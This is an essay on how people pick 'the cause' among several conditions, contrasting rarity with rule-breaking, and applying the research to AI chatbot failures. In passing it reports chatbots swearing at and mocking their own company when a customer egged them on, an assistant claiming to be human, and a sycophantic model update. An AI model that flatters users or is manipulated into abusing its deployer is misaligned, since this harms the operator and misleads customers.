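# Rarity and rule-breaking: judging which condition of an AI failure was abnormal

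## Choosing one cause among many: two meanings of "abnormal"

Causal selection is the practice of picking one of several necessary conditions of an outcome and calling it "the cause". People do this with fires, road accidents, illnesses and failures of AI systems. Work in philosophy, law and psychology has found that they tend to pick the abnormal condition. But "abnormal" has two main meanings. An event can be abnormal because it is rare or because it breaks a rule. It can be rare without breaking any rule, or it can break a rule that people break every day.

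In 2024 the customer-service chatbot of DPD, a parcel company, swore at a customer and wrote a poem about how bad DPD was. The company put the malfunction down to an update of the day before, according to TechRadar's *A customer managed to get the DPD AI chatbot to swear*. The update is one candidate for the cause, but there are others. A chatbot built on a language model gives a particular reply only because several things are in place at once:

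- the weights, which are the numbers that training leaves behind and which turn the text so far into a probability for each possible next word;
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or deployer places before the user's messages;
- the user's input;
- the sampling settings, among them the temperature, which controls how often the model picks its less probable next words;
- any connected tools, such as a parcel-tracking database, whose results enter the text that the model continues.

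A large enough change to any of these would have changed the reply the customer read. (Tools belong on the list only if the reply drew on them.) In DPD's case the update stands out, but so do the customer's messages, since people with a missing parcel rarely ask a help desk for a poem.

Different parties control these conditions. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models distinguishes between the developer (Anthropic itself), the operators who build products on its API (the interface through which other software calls a model) and the end users. Roughly, the developer controls the weights, the operator controls the system prompt and tools, and the user controls the input. The system prompt conventionally comes at the start of a conversation, but since May 2026 operators using Claude Opus 4.8 can also send system messages after a user's turn, according to the release notes in Anthropic's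 *Claude Platform*.

### The match and the oxygen

In the standard example of causal selection, someone drops a lit match in a forest and the forest burns. The fire also needed oxygen, yet people say the match caused it and treat the oxygen as a background condition. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, describe the reverse case, in which people strike matches regularly but nothing burns except on the very rare occasions when oxygen is present. There the oxygen looks like the cause, although the fire still depends on both the match and the oxygen.

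Some philosophers have thought this habit has no place in a theory of causation. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and David Lewis called the everyday practice "invidious discrimination". *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) quotes both and agrees with them about causal structure, its term for the full pattern of what depends on what. It disagrees with them about judgments of what actually caused a particular outcome. It argues that a concept of actual causation that treated every condition alike would add nothing to the causal structure, and people would have little use for it.

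In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2018) give a formal rule for selecting a cause. They describe a situation with variables, call each complete assignment of values a "world", and rank worlds by how normal they are. To test whether a condition was a cause, they change it and check whether the outcome disappears. The altered world counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual one.

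Let M = 1 if someone drops a match, O = 1 if there is oxygen and F = 1 if there is a fire. The actual world is (M, O, F) = (1, 1, 1). Taking away the match gives (0, 1, 0), an ordinary day in the forest, which is more normal than what happened. Taking away the oxygen gives (1, 0, 0), a match dropped in a forest without oxygen, which is far less normal than a fire, so the rule excludes it. When several conditions pass the test, Halpern and Hitchcock grade each one by the most normal world that shows the outcome depends on it.

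Two people can therefore agree on every fact about how a chatbot produced a reply and still name different causes, because they rank the possible causes differently. They may also consider different possible causes to begin with. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) imagine experts explaining one traffic accident. The traffic engineer points to the road design, the sociologist to the pub near the highway, and the psychologist to the driver's recent breakup, all of which are reasonable answers. An engineer and a lawyer reading the same chatbot transcript could easily disagree in the same way.

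Listeners also notice this habit. In an experiment in *Learning from explanations*, people who knew the causal structure of a situation used an explanation to infer how normal the named cause was. If that carries over to corporate statements, a company that blames an update also suggests that the update was abnormal.

### Three kinds of norm

A statistical norm is what usually happens in a given set of cases, and a rare event violates it. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, a man leaves work at 5:30 and normally gets home at 6. One day unusually bad traffic delays him until 6:10. He would also have been on time if he had left at 5:20, but people name the traffic as the cause. With a language model, the rare event might be an odd request, or a word that the model picked despite giving it a probability of one in ten thousand.

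A prescriptive norm is a moral, legal or institutional rule about what ought to happen. Icard and colleagues give the example of the rights that police ought to accord to criminal defendants. Someone can believe that the police seldom respect those rights and still regard each failure as a violation. An engineer who edits a live system prompt without the review her company requires violates a prescriptive norm, and so does a user who asks for something the terms of use prohibit.

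A norm of proper functioning is how a device or component is supposed to work, and a malfunction violates it. *Absence and Abnormality* gives the example of an alarm clock that fails to go off and makes its owner late for a meeting. A chatbot equivalent might be a tracking tool that returns the details of another customer's parcel. Such a fault can be common, and it can happen without anyone breaking a rule.

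Hitchcock and Knobe tested whether this third kind of norm affects causal judgment when there is nobody to blame. They described a machine that short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery, but the red wire is not. One day both touch it. On a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), people's average agreement that the wire's contact caused the short circuit was 4.9 for the red wire and 2.7 for the black wire. The survey, which also included other stories, had 3,422 respondents. The 327 who were philosophy professors or held doctorates in philosophy showed the same pattern.

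Hitchcock and Knobe first classify norms of proper functioning as prescriptive norms, using "supposed to" in a broad sense. They later defend norms of proper functioning separately, because a misplaced wire is not bad in any deep sense. This separation is worth keeping for AI failures, because a bug and a breach of policy usually call for different remedies.

### When both factors are needed and when either is enough

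Halpern and Hitchcock describe two versions of a forest fire with two possible sources, lightning (L) and a dropped match (M). Each variable is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both sources, the equation for the fire is

F = min(L, M),

and the structure is conjunctive: the outcome occurs only if both factors are present. If either source is enough, the equation is

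F = max(L, M),

and the structure is disjunctive.

Suppose a help-desk bot swears only if an update has disabled its profanity filter and a customer eggs it on. This structure is conjunctive. In a disjunctive case, a shop's bot quotes an expired discount if either its system prompt or the connected price database still lists it. When both still list it, neither outdated listing is necessary for the error, because correcting one leaves the other to supply the wrong figure. The "but-for" test, which courts use in injury cases, asks whether the harm would have occurred without the act, so it counts neither listing as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock count both as causes by testing each in a situation where the other is absent.

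The structure also changes how a violated norm affects people's judgments. Icard and colleagues found that abnormality makes a factor seem more of a cause when both factors are needed for the outcome, and less of one when either is enough. Most of the conditions listed above are needed together, as a reply needs both weights and an input, but redundant sources of the same error are common enough that one has to check for them.

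### Rare among which cases?

An event is rare relative to a set of cases, called its reference class, and a language model's chats can be grouped into many such sets. Suppose a model handles ten million chats a day, and a thousand of them, or one in 10,000, ask about drug doses. If 900 of those thousand come through a hospital's product that has 3,000 chats a day, questions about drug doses make up 30 per cent of that product's chats. Whether such a question is unusual depends on whether it is compared with all the model's chats or only with the hospital product's, and nothing in the transcript determines which comparison to use.

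Hogg (2025), in *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*, reported that a customer of the British bank Virgin Money asked its chatbot whether he could merge two of his Virgin Money savings accounts, and the bot told him not to use words like "virgin". The word might be uncommon and occasionally rude in a general chat service, but it is ordinary in messages to Virgin Money. Compared with those messages, the customer's input was normal, which leaves the bot's handling of the word as the candidate for the abnormal condition. The bot was an older one that used basic language processing, and the bank said that more was involved than a single blocked word. The bank also chose a different reference class when it described the bot as "not typical of our other AI customer service tools".

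System prompts raise the same difficulty. Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps use one at the start of every conversation, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, but updates to that text do not apply to the API, where a developer can write a different prompt or send none. A missing system prompt would therefore be very unusual in an app conversation but is ordinary in an API call. The text also varies within the apps. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

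Rarity also depends on whether we compare a person with other people or with that person's own past. Halpern and Hitchcock mention research on whether causal judgments follow what is typical for the individual or for the population. A user who writes every message as a scene from a novel is unusual among users, but another such message is not unusual for that user. Rules also vary, since one operator may forbid a request that another allows, but we can at least look up the terms.

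### Why people single out the abnormal condition

Hitchcock and Knobe explain this selection by arguing that it points to what should be changed. Causal structure identifies everything that someone could have altered to prevent an outcome. A student who failed a test would have escaped the F if a lion had eaten the teacher, if gravity had weakened, or if she had drunk less the night before, but only the last is worth her attention. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that the ordinary criteria for naming a cause are useful because they tend to lead people to the best point of intervention, though they do not claim that people consciously look for it. They give a separate reason for each kind of norm.

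Statistical norms matter in choosing a cause because the remedy should also work in future cases. Imagine that a journal's reviewer rejects a paper because it uses "and" more than three times on a page. The author could have avoided the rejection by cutting the word or getting another reviewer, but only getting another reviewer would help with the next paper. Similarly, a deployer who rewrites a chatbot's instructions to handle one freak message has prepared for a message that may never come again.

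Moral norms give a different reason. If we can prevent a harm either by stopping someone from doing wrong or by imposing on someone who has done nothing wrong, it is better to stop the wrongdoing, even when both would work equally well.

When the norm is one of proper functioning, the worry is that a fix will have side effects. In one factory example, Lauren's job is to oil the machines and Jane's is not. Lauren forgets, and a machine breaks down. Jane could have prevented the breakdown too, but the rest of the production line relies on her being elsewhere, and if she sometimes filled in, the two would have to coordinate every day. Making Lauren do her job restores a system that already worked. People's causal judgments fit this reasoning. On a scale from 0 to 6, they gave an average of 3.34 to the claim that Lauren caused the breakdown and 0.37 to the claim that Jane did.

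The guidance is fallible, as Hitchcock and Knobe accept. RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) described complaints in February 2026 from callers to the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, who said its AI assistant, Olive, asked for their date of birth and then rambled about its mother. A Woolworths spokesperson told the news site Crikey, in a statement quoted by The Sizzle, that a team member had written the birthday responses several years earlier. On that account, Olive was following its script, although it seemed to be malfunctioning, and the callers had given the answer it asked for. The script was the thing to change, and the company removed it, but it was not abnormal in any of the three senses unless bad taste counts as a violation.

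Philosophers also disagree about the theory. On a rival view, people making causal judgments look for dependencies that would also hold in other circumstances. *Invariance and Causation by Absence* (The Brains Blog, 2021) expresses doubt that this view would predict much influence of normality. Halpern and Hitchcock see the two ideas as closely related, because dependencies that hold in normal circumstances are the useful ones to carry over. McDonald's *Norms in Actual Causation* (2024) questions whether the finding that norms shape causal judgments shows that causation itself is partly normative. For AI incidents, the finding about judgments is enough, since the question is whom and what people will name as causes.

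### Rarity and rules together

Rarity and rule-breaking are easy to confuse. Halpern and Hitchcock say that the different kinds of norm often serve as "heuristic substitutes for one another", so when we lack figures on how often people do something, we reason from how they ought to behave. The substitution can also go wrong in the other direction. Less than a century ago, schools forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, as if the majority's habit were a duty. Hitchcock and Knobe go further and suggest that people combine both considerations into one overall judgment of how normal an event is. *Following the FAD* objects that theories of this kind give prescriptive norms too little priority and so misdescribe what people say about Lauren and Jane.

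Rarity and rule-breaking conflict only when they single out different conditions as abnormal. The table sorts some conditions of a chatbot failure by how common they are and whether they broke a rule. It has no separate category for malfunctions, so a bug that breaks nobody's rule belongs under "permitted", even though it violates a norm of proper functioning.

| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
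| Rare | A customer asks a parcel company's chatbot for a poem. Only rarity marks the request out. | An engineer edits the live system prompt without the required review. Rarity and the rule both mark the edit out. |
| Common | A customer asks where a parcel is. Like the oxygen, the question stays in the background. | Employees paste confidential files into a chatbot every day, against company policy. Only the rule marks the pasting out. |

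Among the incidents of 2025, the unauthorized change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok counts as both rare and forbidden, while Anthropic's inference bugs and OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update count as permitted. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a 2025 lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI's appeal to its terms of use would classify the user's messages as forbidden but leave open how common such messages are.

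## The professor and the pens: experiments that separate rarity from rule-breaking

Most people keep most rules, so someone who breaks a rule usually also does something rare. When experimenters find that people name rule-breakers as causes, either the rule-breaking or the rarity could explain the result. Suppose a company's mainframe crashes whenever two people log in at once, so a policy allows logins only from the ground floor. One employee logs in from the ground floor at the same moment as another logs in from the second floor, and the system crashes. Neither knew about the other. *Two types of typicality* (Sytsma, Livengood and Rose, 2012) reports that people are significantly more likely to say that the employee on the second floor caused the crash than the one on the ground floor, although the crash needed both logins. The philosopher Julia Driver suggested that rarity alone might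 explain such results, since employees presumably do not break company policy very often.

To test her suggestion, one needs a rule that people break all the time.

### The missing pens

In *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (Knobe and Fraser, 2008), participants read about a university department where the receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are not, but both do, even though the receptionist has emailed reminders of the rule. One Monday morning, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left. Participants rated how far they agreed that Professor Smith caused the problem, and how far they agreed that the assistant did.

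Both characters did what people in their position usually do, so rarity gave readers no reason to see one as more of a cause than the other. Readers still agreed far more that Professor Smith had caused the problem. So people do not respond to rarity alone, though it could have its own effect alongside that of rules.

Readers might also hold a professor to a higher standard than an assistant, whatever the rules about pens. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe, in *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments* (2015), used a version in which professors may take pens too, and kept the rest of the story the same. People were less inclined to call the professor the cause when he had permission. Phillips and colleagues explain this by the alternatives that people regard as relevant. When the professor breaks a rule, it seems relevant to ask what would have happened if he had left the pen alone,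 but that question hardly comes up when he is allowed to take it.

Roxborough and Cumby (2009), in *Folk psychological concepts*, tested rarity against rule-breaking. In their version, professors still habitually took pens despite the rule against it, but assistants rarely took any, so the professor broke a rule while the assistant did something unusual. They expected people to rate the assistant as more of a cause than Knobe and Fraser's participants had. According to Sytsma and colleagues, the difference was not significant. Roxborough and Cumby then compared the professor's ratings instead, found that these had fallen (p = 0.002), and concluded that rarity does matter.

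This evidence is thin because Roxborough and Cumby had not predicted the result, they were comparing their own participants with another team's students in another country, and one of the two samples had only 18 people. Sytsma and colleagues therefore reran the comparison, randomly assigning 151 people to one of three versions: the original, Roxborough and Cumby's, and a new one in which the professor's act was rare and the assistant's common. The ratings did not differ significantly with how common the acts were. In case the rule had masked any effect of rarity, they removed all mention of permission and tested another 183 people. Rarity again had no discernible effect, and the average ratings for common and rare acts were virtually identical.

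If the drop in the professor's ratings had been real, it would have been an example of supersession, in which one factor seems less of a cause because the other necessary factor violates a norm. Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues introduce this effect in *Causal Supersession* with *Carter v. Towne*, an 1870 court case. The defendant sold gunpowder to a child, whose mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could reach it. The child found it and was hurt, and the court declined to treat the sale as the legal cause of the injury.

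Kominsky and colleagues found a similar tendency in ordinary causal judgments. People rate one agent as less of a cause when another agent violates a norm, even if the first agent's behavior is unchanged. One explanation is that misconduct makes people imagine what would have happened without it. If the mother and aunt had put the gunpowder out of reach, the sale would have done no harm, so the sale seems like a weak cause. By the same reasoning, a user's breach of the terms of use could make a developer seem less of a cause of a chatbot's reply, even if the developer did nothing differently.

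### When either factor would have been enough

The pen scenario has a single causal structure, in which the receptionist runs out of pens only if both people take one. Icard and colleagues (2017) varied the structure as well as the norm. They ran one experiment on rule-breaking, with 426 participants in the analysis, and another on rarity, with 370. Participants gave their causal judgments on 7-point scales.

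| Experiment and structure | Factor violates the norm | Factor conforms to the norm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking, both factors needed | 5.61 | 3.37 | +2.24 |
| Rule-breaking, either enough | 3.25 | 4.18 | −0.93 |
| Rarity, both factors needed | 5.58 | 4.58 | +1.00 |
| Rarity, either enough | 3.89 | 4.67 | −0.78 |

Icard and colleagues use "abnormal inflation" for the higher causal rating a violation gets when both factors are needed for the outcome, and "abnormal deflation" for the lower rating it gets when either factor is enough. Both effects appeared for rule-breaking and for rarity.

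Deflation is the more surprising result. Suppose two engineers change a chatbot's configuration at the same moment, one with approval and one without, and either change alone would have taken the bot offline. If people follow the pattern in the table, they will rate the engineer without approval as less of a cause than if she had had it.

Icard and colleagues explain both effects by the questions people ask about each factor. People ask whether the outcome would still have happened without an abnormal factor, but whether a normal factor would have been enough to produce it. When both factors are needed, the outcome would not have happened without the abnormal one, so people give that factor a high rating. When either is enough, the outcome would have happened anyway, so they give the abnormal factor a low rating. For example, the approved change would have taken the bot offline even without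 the unapproved one. Icard and colleagues turned this reasoning into a formula for causal strength.

The two experiments used different stories, so the table doesn't show that breaking a rule counts about twice as much as being rare. Any other difference between the stories could have moved the ratings. Nobody can say how rare an act must be to equal a given breach of the rules, so the two violations can't be matched in size either. When both factors were needed, the rule-breaking factor and the rare factor had nearly identical ratings (5.61 and 5.58). Almost all the difference between the two effects comes from the factors that violated nothing (3.37 and 4.58), and the stories could easily account for that.

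A fair comparison would vary rarity and permission within one story, as the pen studies do. Rarity had no effect in those studies when it meant that few people in a group behaved that way. But Icard and colleagues found that rarity made a full point's difference in other stories, so the pen studies do not show that rarity never matters.

### Tools that malfunction

An AI failure involves software as well as people, and nobody reprimands software, so experiments on tools are relevant. Kominsky and Phillips (2019), in *Immoral professors and malfunctioning tools*, started from earlier findings, as they describe them, that moral violations affected people's causal judgments of agents but not of the inanimate tools those agents used. If someone uses a tool to do something forbidden, people judge the person to be more of a cause than if it were allowed, but judge the tool about the same.

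The desire to hold someone accountable doesn't seem to fully explain why rules influence causal judgments. Kominsky and Phillips point out that artifacts have norms too, since a tool can fail to work as it should. They found that a malfunction affects judgments of an artifact in much the same way as wrongdoing affects judgments of an agent. They also shifted causal judgments without any wrongdoing or malfunction, by making an alternative possibility seem more relevant.

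This suggests why the asymmetry arose. When a person misuses a working tool, the obvious alternative is that the person behaves differently, but when the tool is faulty, the obvious alternative is that it works. The result fits the survey in which people blamed a short circuit on the wire that was not supposed to touch the battery, even though a wire cannot know what it is supposed to do.

These findings suggest that a bug in the code that picks a chatbot's next word could make that code seem more of a cause, even if no one at the company broke a rule. But a user's breach of the terms should do little to make a model that behaved as usual seem more of a cause. That assumes people think of the model as a tool. If they see it as closer to an agent, the results for agents may be a better guide.

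### Whether the agent knew

Kirfel and Lagnado (2018), in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, tested whether the effect of rarity depends on what the agents know. Participants watched animated clips about two drivers, Tom and Ben, who use the two central parking spaces in a market place. A delivery truck also needs to park there on Fridays. In the conjunctive version, the truck needs one space, so it is blocked only if both men have parked. In the disjunctive version, it needs both spaces, so either man's car is enough to block it.

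Tom always parks there from Monday to Thursday. Ben either does the same or stays away until Friday. On Friday both men park, the truck arrives and the shops get no delivery. Some participants saw a sign for drivers about the Friday truck, and others saw none. The sign did not forbid parking, so neither man broke a rule. The 453 participants in the analysis rated from 0 to 10 how far each man caused the outcome.

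In the conjunctive version, rarity affected the ratings only when the sign was there. With the sign, Ben, as the infrequent parker, averaged 6.07 and Tom averaged 4.86. Without it, the two men's ratings did not differ significantly. Knowledge also raised ratings overall, from 5.03 to 6.71 across both structures.

Icard and colleagues' model doesn't account for what the agents know, so it predicts that Ben's absence from Monday to Thursday makes his parking on Friday abnormal whether or not he has read a sign. But the sign may have changed how thoughtless he seemed. In the version where he parks rarely, he picks the one day of the week for which the sign announces a truck, while Tom is only doing what he always does. A reader could easily blame Ben for that choice without thinking about how often he parks.

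The disjunctive version gave weaker support for deflation. Tom, the frequent parker, averaged 6.66 and Ben 6.16. Among only the participants who had seen the sign, the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.063), but Kirfel and Lagnado still regard the overall pattern as support for the model. The experiment also counts against Harinen's (2017) rival proposal that people match unusual effects to unusual causes. The truck came only on Fridays in every version, so the blocked delivery was equally frequent in each, but the effects of rarity still appeared.

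In Kirfel and Lagnado's second experiment, the truck could come on any day, on average once every nine days or once every four weeks. Among 735 participants, how often Ben parked no longer affected how he compared with Tom (p = 0.85). Kirfel and Lagnado conclude that rarity loses its influence when the outcome depends on chance. That could limit how useful the theory is for language models, which usually pick their words partly by chance.

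Whether people know about a rule matters as well. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) cites experiments by Kirfel and Phillips in which people who unknowingly broke a norm seemed no more of a cause than people who kept it. If that holds more widely, an engineer who skips a review she has never heard of should seem less of a cause than a colleague who skips it deliberately. Kirfel and Phillips explain their finding by proposing that an unknowing violation does not prompt people to imagine the agent behaving differently. The finding also fits the view that causal judgments express blame, since people blame an unknowing offender less.

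### A habit is different from a common practice

An act can be unusual compared with what other people do or with what the person has done before. Sytsma and colleagues call the first standard a population-level norm and the second an agent-level norm.

Sytsma and colleagues argue that both comparisons work against the standard claim that rarity makes an agent more of a cause. On their account, people who say someone caused a bad outcome mostly mean that she is responsible for it. How other people behave should then make little difference, because "everybody was doing it" is a poor excuse. Her own habits should matter, but in the opposite direction from what the standard claim predicts. If a habitual jaywalker and an occasional one each cause an accident, they think the habitual one is more to blame, because her habit made an accident more likely in the long run.

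Their evidence for the first of these predictions was the null results, described above, for what is common in a group. To test the second, they rewrote the pen story so that each character took pens either almost every time he passed the desk or hardly ever. In a test with 216 people, participants rated the assistant as more of a cause than the professor when the assistant had permission and took pens habitually, while the professor broke the rule but rarely took them. When the story didn't mention permission, another 167 people also gave higher causal ratings to characters who took pens habitually.

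In the story, the two men take their pens in the morning and the receptionist runs out later in the day. Readers might therefore have rated a habitual taker as more of a cause because they assumed he had returned and taken more pens. To test this, Sytsma and colleagues removed the delay and ran the experiment with 198 people, and the result was the same. They then gave each of 760 people one of 16 versions of the story, which covered every combination of what was typical for each character and for his group. Personal habit raised the ratings, while the group's behaviour had no effect.

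These findings seem to contradict Kirfel and Lagnado, whose participants gave the higher rating to the man who rarely parked. The results may differ because only some habits are dangerous. Every pen that someone takes brings the receptionist closer to running out, whereas parking from Monday to Thursday cannot block a truck that comes only on Fridays. In the second parking experiment, where the truck could come on any day, regular parking did add to the risk. Tom's habit could then have raised his rating while the rarity of Ben's parking raised Ben's, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Neither team tested this explanation, but it would account for the null result without assuming that people stop caring about rarity once chance is involved.

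If this is right, the usual claim that people pick the rare condition as the cause needs qualifying when the condition is something a person does. A user who sends a chatbot risky requests every day may seem more of a cause of a bad reply than a user who sends one for the first time, even though such a request is more unusual for the first-time user.

### What people mean by "cause"

The dispute over rarity is part of a larger one about why norms affect causal judgments. Icard and colleagues and Kominsky and Phillips give counterfactual explanations, in which people judge causes by considering what would have happened otherwise, and norms influence which possibilities come to mind. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, defend a later theory of this type. On these theories, a rule can affect a causal judgment in the same way a statistic can, without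 anyone being blamed.

Sytsma and colleagues think that "cause" is a partly moral word when people apply it to agents. On this view, someone who says the professor caused the problem is using the word correctly and saying something close to "the professor is responsible". If they are right, the effect of norms is neither an error nor a sign of how people imagine alternatives.

Samland and Waldmann (2016), in *How prescriptive norms influence causal inferences*, argue that norms affect causal judgments because the test question is ambiguous. When asked whether an agent caused something, people may think the question is about what she contributed or about whether she is morally accountable. Those who interpret it the second way consider whether she broke a rule, and also mitigating factors such as what she intended and whether she knew about the rule. Samland and Waldmann report five experiments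 that favour this explanation over the counterfactual one and over the view that blame distorts people's estimates of causal strength. If they are right, two people who disagree about whether "the update" or "the user" caused a chatbot's reply may be answering different questions.

The psychologist Mark Alicke thinks that blame distorts causal judgment. In his view, causation is purely descriptive, but when people dislike someone, they first want to blame that person and then exaggerate the person's causal contribution to justify the blame. In Alicke's 1992 experiment, participants read about a speeding driver who collided with another car while hurrying home to hide either an anniversary present for his parents or a vial of cocaine. They rated him as more of a cause of the collision when he was hiding cocaine.

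Sytsma later found, as Güver and Kneer explain, that people also think the man with the cocaine is the worse driver. Poor driving is a good reason to hold someone responsible for a crash, so the result may not show bias, even though the vial had no obvious bearing on the collision. To show bias, an experimenter needs a violation that gives people no relevant information about the agent.

### Rules that have nothing to do with the harm

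Güver and Kneer looked for such violations in pointless rules. They analysed responses from 2,688 participants across five experiments. In one story, based on a real criminal case, a technician at a music festival sprays coloured powder over the crowd. Nobody there knows the powder is combustible. A man's lit cigarette ignites it, injuring several people.

One group of participants read a version that mentioned no rule. Another read that the festival prohibited smoking, a rule relevant to the fire. In a third version, the festival prohibited going topless, and the man came in his underwear. In a fourth, the organisers had asked everybody to wear a green cap for a world record attempt, and the man decided not to wear one. His bare chest and missing cap had nothing to do with the fire, but participants rated him as more of a cause in both versions than when the story mentioned no rule.

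Güver and Kneer then showed a new group of people two versions on the same page, one without a rule and one with a violation. They also repeated both designs with a second story, in which a man leaves rubbish bags outside his building and sparks from a construction worker's saw set them alight. The relevant rule prohibited storing things near entrances, while the irrelevant rules required blue bags or a special sailor's knot.

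The table gives each violation's effect on the man's causal rating as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. Psychologists often call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Rule that the man broke | One version per participant | Two versions side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Festival: no smoking | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| Festival: no going topless | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Festival: green cap | 0.45 | 0.04 |
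| Rubbish: nothing near entrances | 1.85 | 0.79 |
| Rubbish: blue bags | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Rubbish: sailor's knot | 0.89 | 0.13 |

When participants saw both versions, most gave the man the same causal rating whether or not he had broken an irrelevant rule. Güver and Kneer infer that people regard such a rule as irrelevant once they think about it, and that its effect on people who read only one version is therefore a bias. Relevant rules still affected ratings in the same comparison. Some participants may have seen what the experimenter had changed and answered consistently to avoid looking foolish, but that would not explain this difference between relevant and irrelevant rules.

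Güver and Kneer tested whether people gave the man who ignored rules about bags a higher causal rating because they thought he should have foreseen the accident. They asked some participants how foreseeable an injury was before revealing that one had happened. Breaking the pointless rules made no significant difference to those answers, but it still raised the man's causal rating after the accident. The same thing happened in a third story, about a shooting range. Participants who already knew the outcome did rate the injury as more foreseeable if the man had broken an irrelevant rule, which Güver and Kneer attributed to hindsight.

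These results are hard to explain on Sytsma's view, since a missing cap should not make anyone responsible for a fire. They are also hard to explain on the counterfactual theories. If people imagine the man obeying the rule, they imagine him in a green cap with the same cigarette, and the powder still ignites. Samland and Waldmann can explain the results more easily, because they claim only that people sometimes take the question to be about accountability, whether or not they answer it sensibly.

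In one of the stories, however, obeying the supposedly irrelevant rule could have prevented the harm. The shooting range prohibited anyone from shooting without protective gloves and glasses, and the man wore neither. Wearing them would not have saved the hiker he hit, but he could also have obeyed the rule by not shooting. A counterfactual theorist can say that people had this alternative in mind. The same defence does not work for the sailor's knot, because the rubbish would have burned however he tied the bag.

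Güver and Kneer also found that the effect of a violation on causal ratings disappeared when they controlled for blame. Blame could have distorted participants' causal judgments, or participants could have blamed the man more because they found him more of a cause. Participants answered both questions after reading the same story, so the statistical pattern alone cannot establish which judgment came first.

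The effect of relevant rules is harder to explain as bias. It shrank in the side-by-side comparison but remained substantial, and about two thirds of participants in the festival study still rated the man who broke the smoking ban differently from the man who did not. Güver and Kneer suggest, without committing to the idea, that some biases persist even when people can see them, as framing effects do. The most cautious reading is that bias accounts for part of the effect of a relevant rule and nearly all the effect of a pointless one.

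This matters in practice for companies that publish long usage policies, because a user may well have broken some term unrelated to the harm, such as a ban on sharing an account. If the finding carries over, mentioning the breach would make the user seem more of a cause to anyone who reads only that version of events.

### The reply from deflation

Abnormal deflation is the counterfactual camp's best answer to the bias view. If people exaggerate the causal role of someone they want to blame, they should do so whether or not the outcome needed that person's act. They should want to blame the engineer who changed the chatbot without approval just as much when a colleague's approved change would have taken it offline anyway. Yet Icard and colleagues found that when either factor was enough to cause the outcome, breaking a rule lowered the causal rating from 4.18 to 3.25, a drop that a general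 tendency to exaggerate the role of rule-breakers cannot produce.

The argument is weaker against Samland and Waldmann. People may well hold someone less accountable for a harm that would have happened without her, so a question about accountability could also produce lower ratings for the rule-breaker. But if the ratings measured accountability, they would mean that people find her less accountable than if she had done the same thing with permission, and it is hard to see why they would.

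Malfunctions pose a different problem for both views. A broken tool is not accountable and it makes little sense to resent it, but people treat its failure much as they treat a person's misconduct. Defenders of the moral views can answer that people extend ideas of fault to machines, but they then have to explain why the ratings depend on what the tool was for.

In Kirfel and Lagnado's parking study, participants also gave higher causal ratings overall when either car was enough to block the truck (6.52) than when it took both (5.27). Counterfactual theories usually predict the opposite, because when either car is enough, neither driver could have prevented the problem alone.

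Güver and Kneer's stories do not separate the explanations, because each story is conjunctive. The festival fire needed both the powder and the cigarette, and the rubbish fire needed both the bags and the sparks. A disjunctive story with a pointless rule would separate the explanations. Suppose two smokers stand in the cloud of powder, either cigarette is enough to ignite it, and one smoker has refused to wear the green cap. If blame is distorting people's judgments, his rating should still rise, but on the counterfactual theories it should fall or stay the same.

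The 2025 experiments provide new support for inflation itself. In all three of Güver and Kneer's stories, people who read a single version rated the man as much more of a cause when he had broken a relevant rule, and the smallest of these effects was a full standard deviation. The experiments did not vary rarity, so they provide no evidence about its effect. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), Rehder, Zheng and colleagues asked each participant to judge both how an event might have turned out under different conditions and which of several potential causes was responsible for it. If people select causes by imagining alternatives, their answers to the two questions should be related.

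## A measure of causal strength, worked through on a chatbot failure

Icard and colleagues' formula starts from a guess about how people decide whether one event caused another. People can't imagine every way things might have gone differently, so they imagine a few. Icard and Knobe (2016), in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, first described this as random sampling, in which normal possibilities come to mind more often than abnormal ones.

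### Two tests and their weights

Suppose that the event in question (C), the other factor (A) and the outcome (E) all happened. Someone who wonders whether C caused E goes through a series of rounds. In each, she imagines C either absent or present, and then runs a test.

- If she has imagined C absent, she tests whether it was necessary. She leaves A as it was and checks whether E would have failed to happen.
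- If she has imagined C present, she tests whether it was sufficient. She lets A vary as well and checks whether E would still have happened.

The causal strength of C is the share of rounds in which C passes. Let P(C) be the chance that she imagines C present, which is higher the more normal C is. Over many rounds, the share approaches

strength of C = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency,

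where "necessity" and "sufficiency" are the chances that C passes each test.

Icard and colleagues fix A when testing for necessity and vary it when testing for sufficiency. Their reason is that people are content if a cause happened to be necessary in the actual circumstances, but want it to be sufficient even if the circumstances had been slightly different.

In a conjunctive structure, E never happens without C, so necessity is 1. With C in place, E happens only if A does, so sufficiency is P(A). The formula becomes

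strength of C = (1 − P(C)) × 1 + P(C) × P(A) = 1 − P(C) + P(C)P(A).

In a disjunctive structure, A is still there to produce E when C is gone, so necessity is 0. C guarantees E by itself, so sufficiency is 1, and

strength of C = (1 − P(C)) × 0 + P(C) × 1 = P(C).

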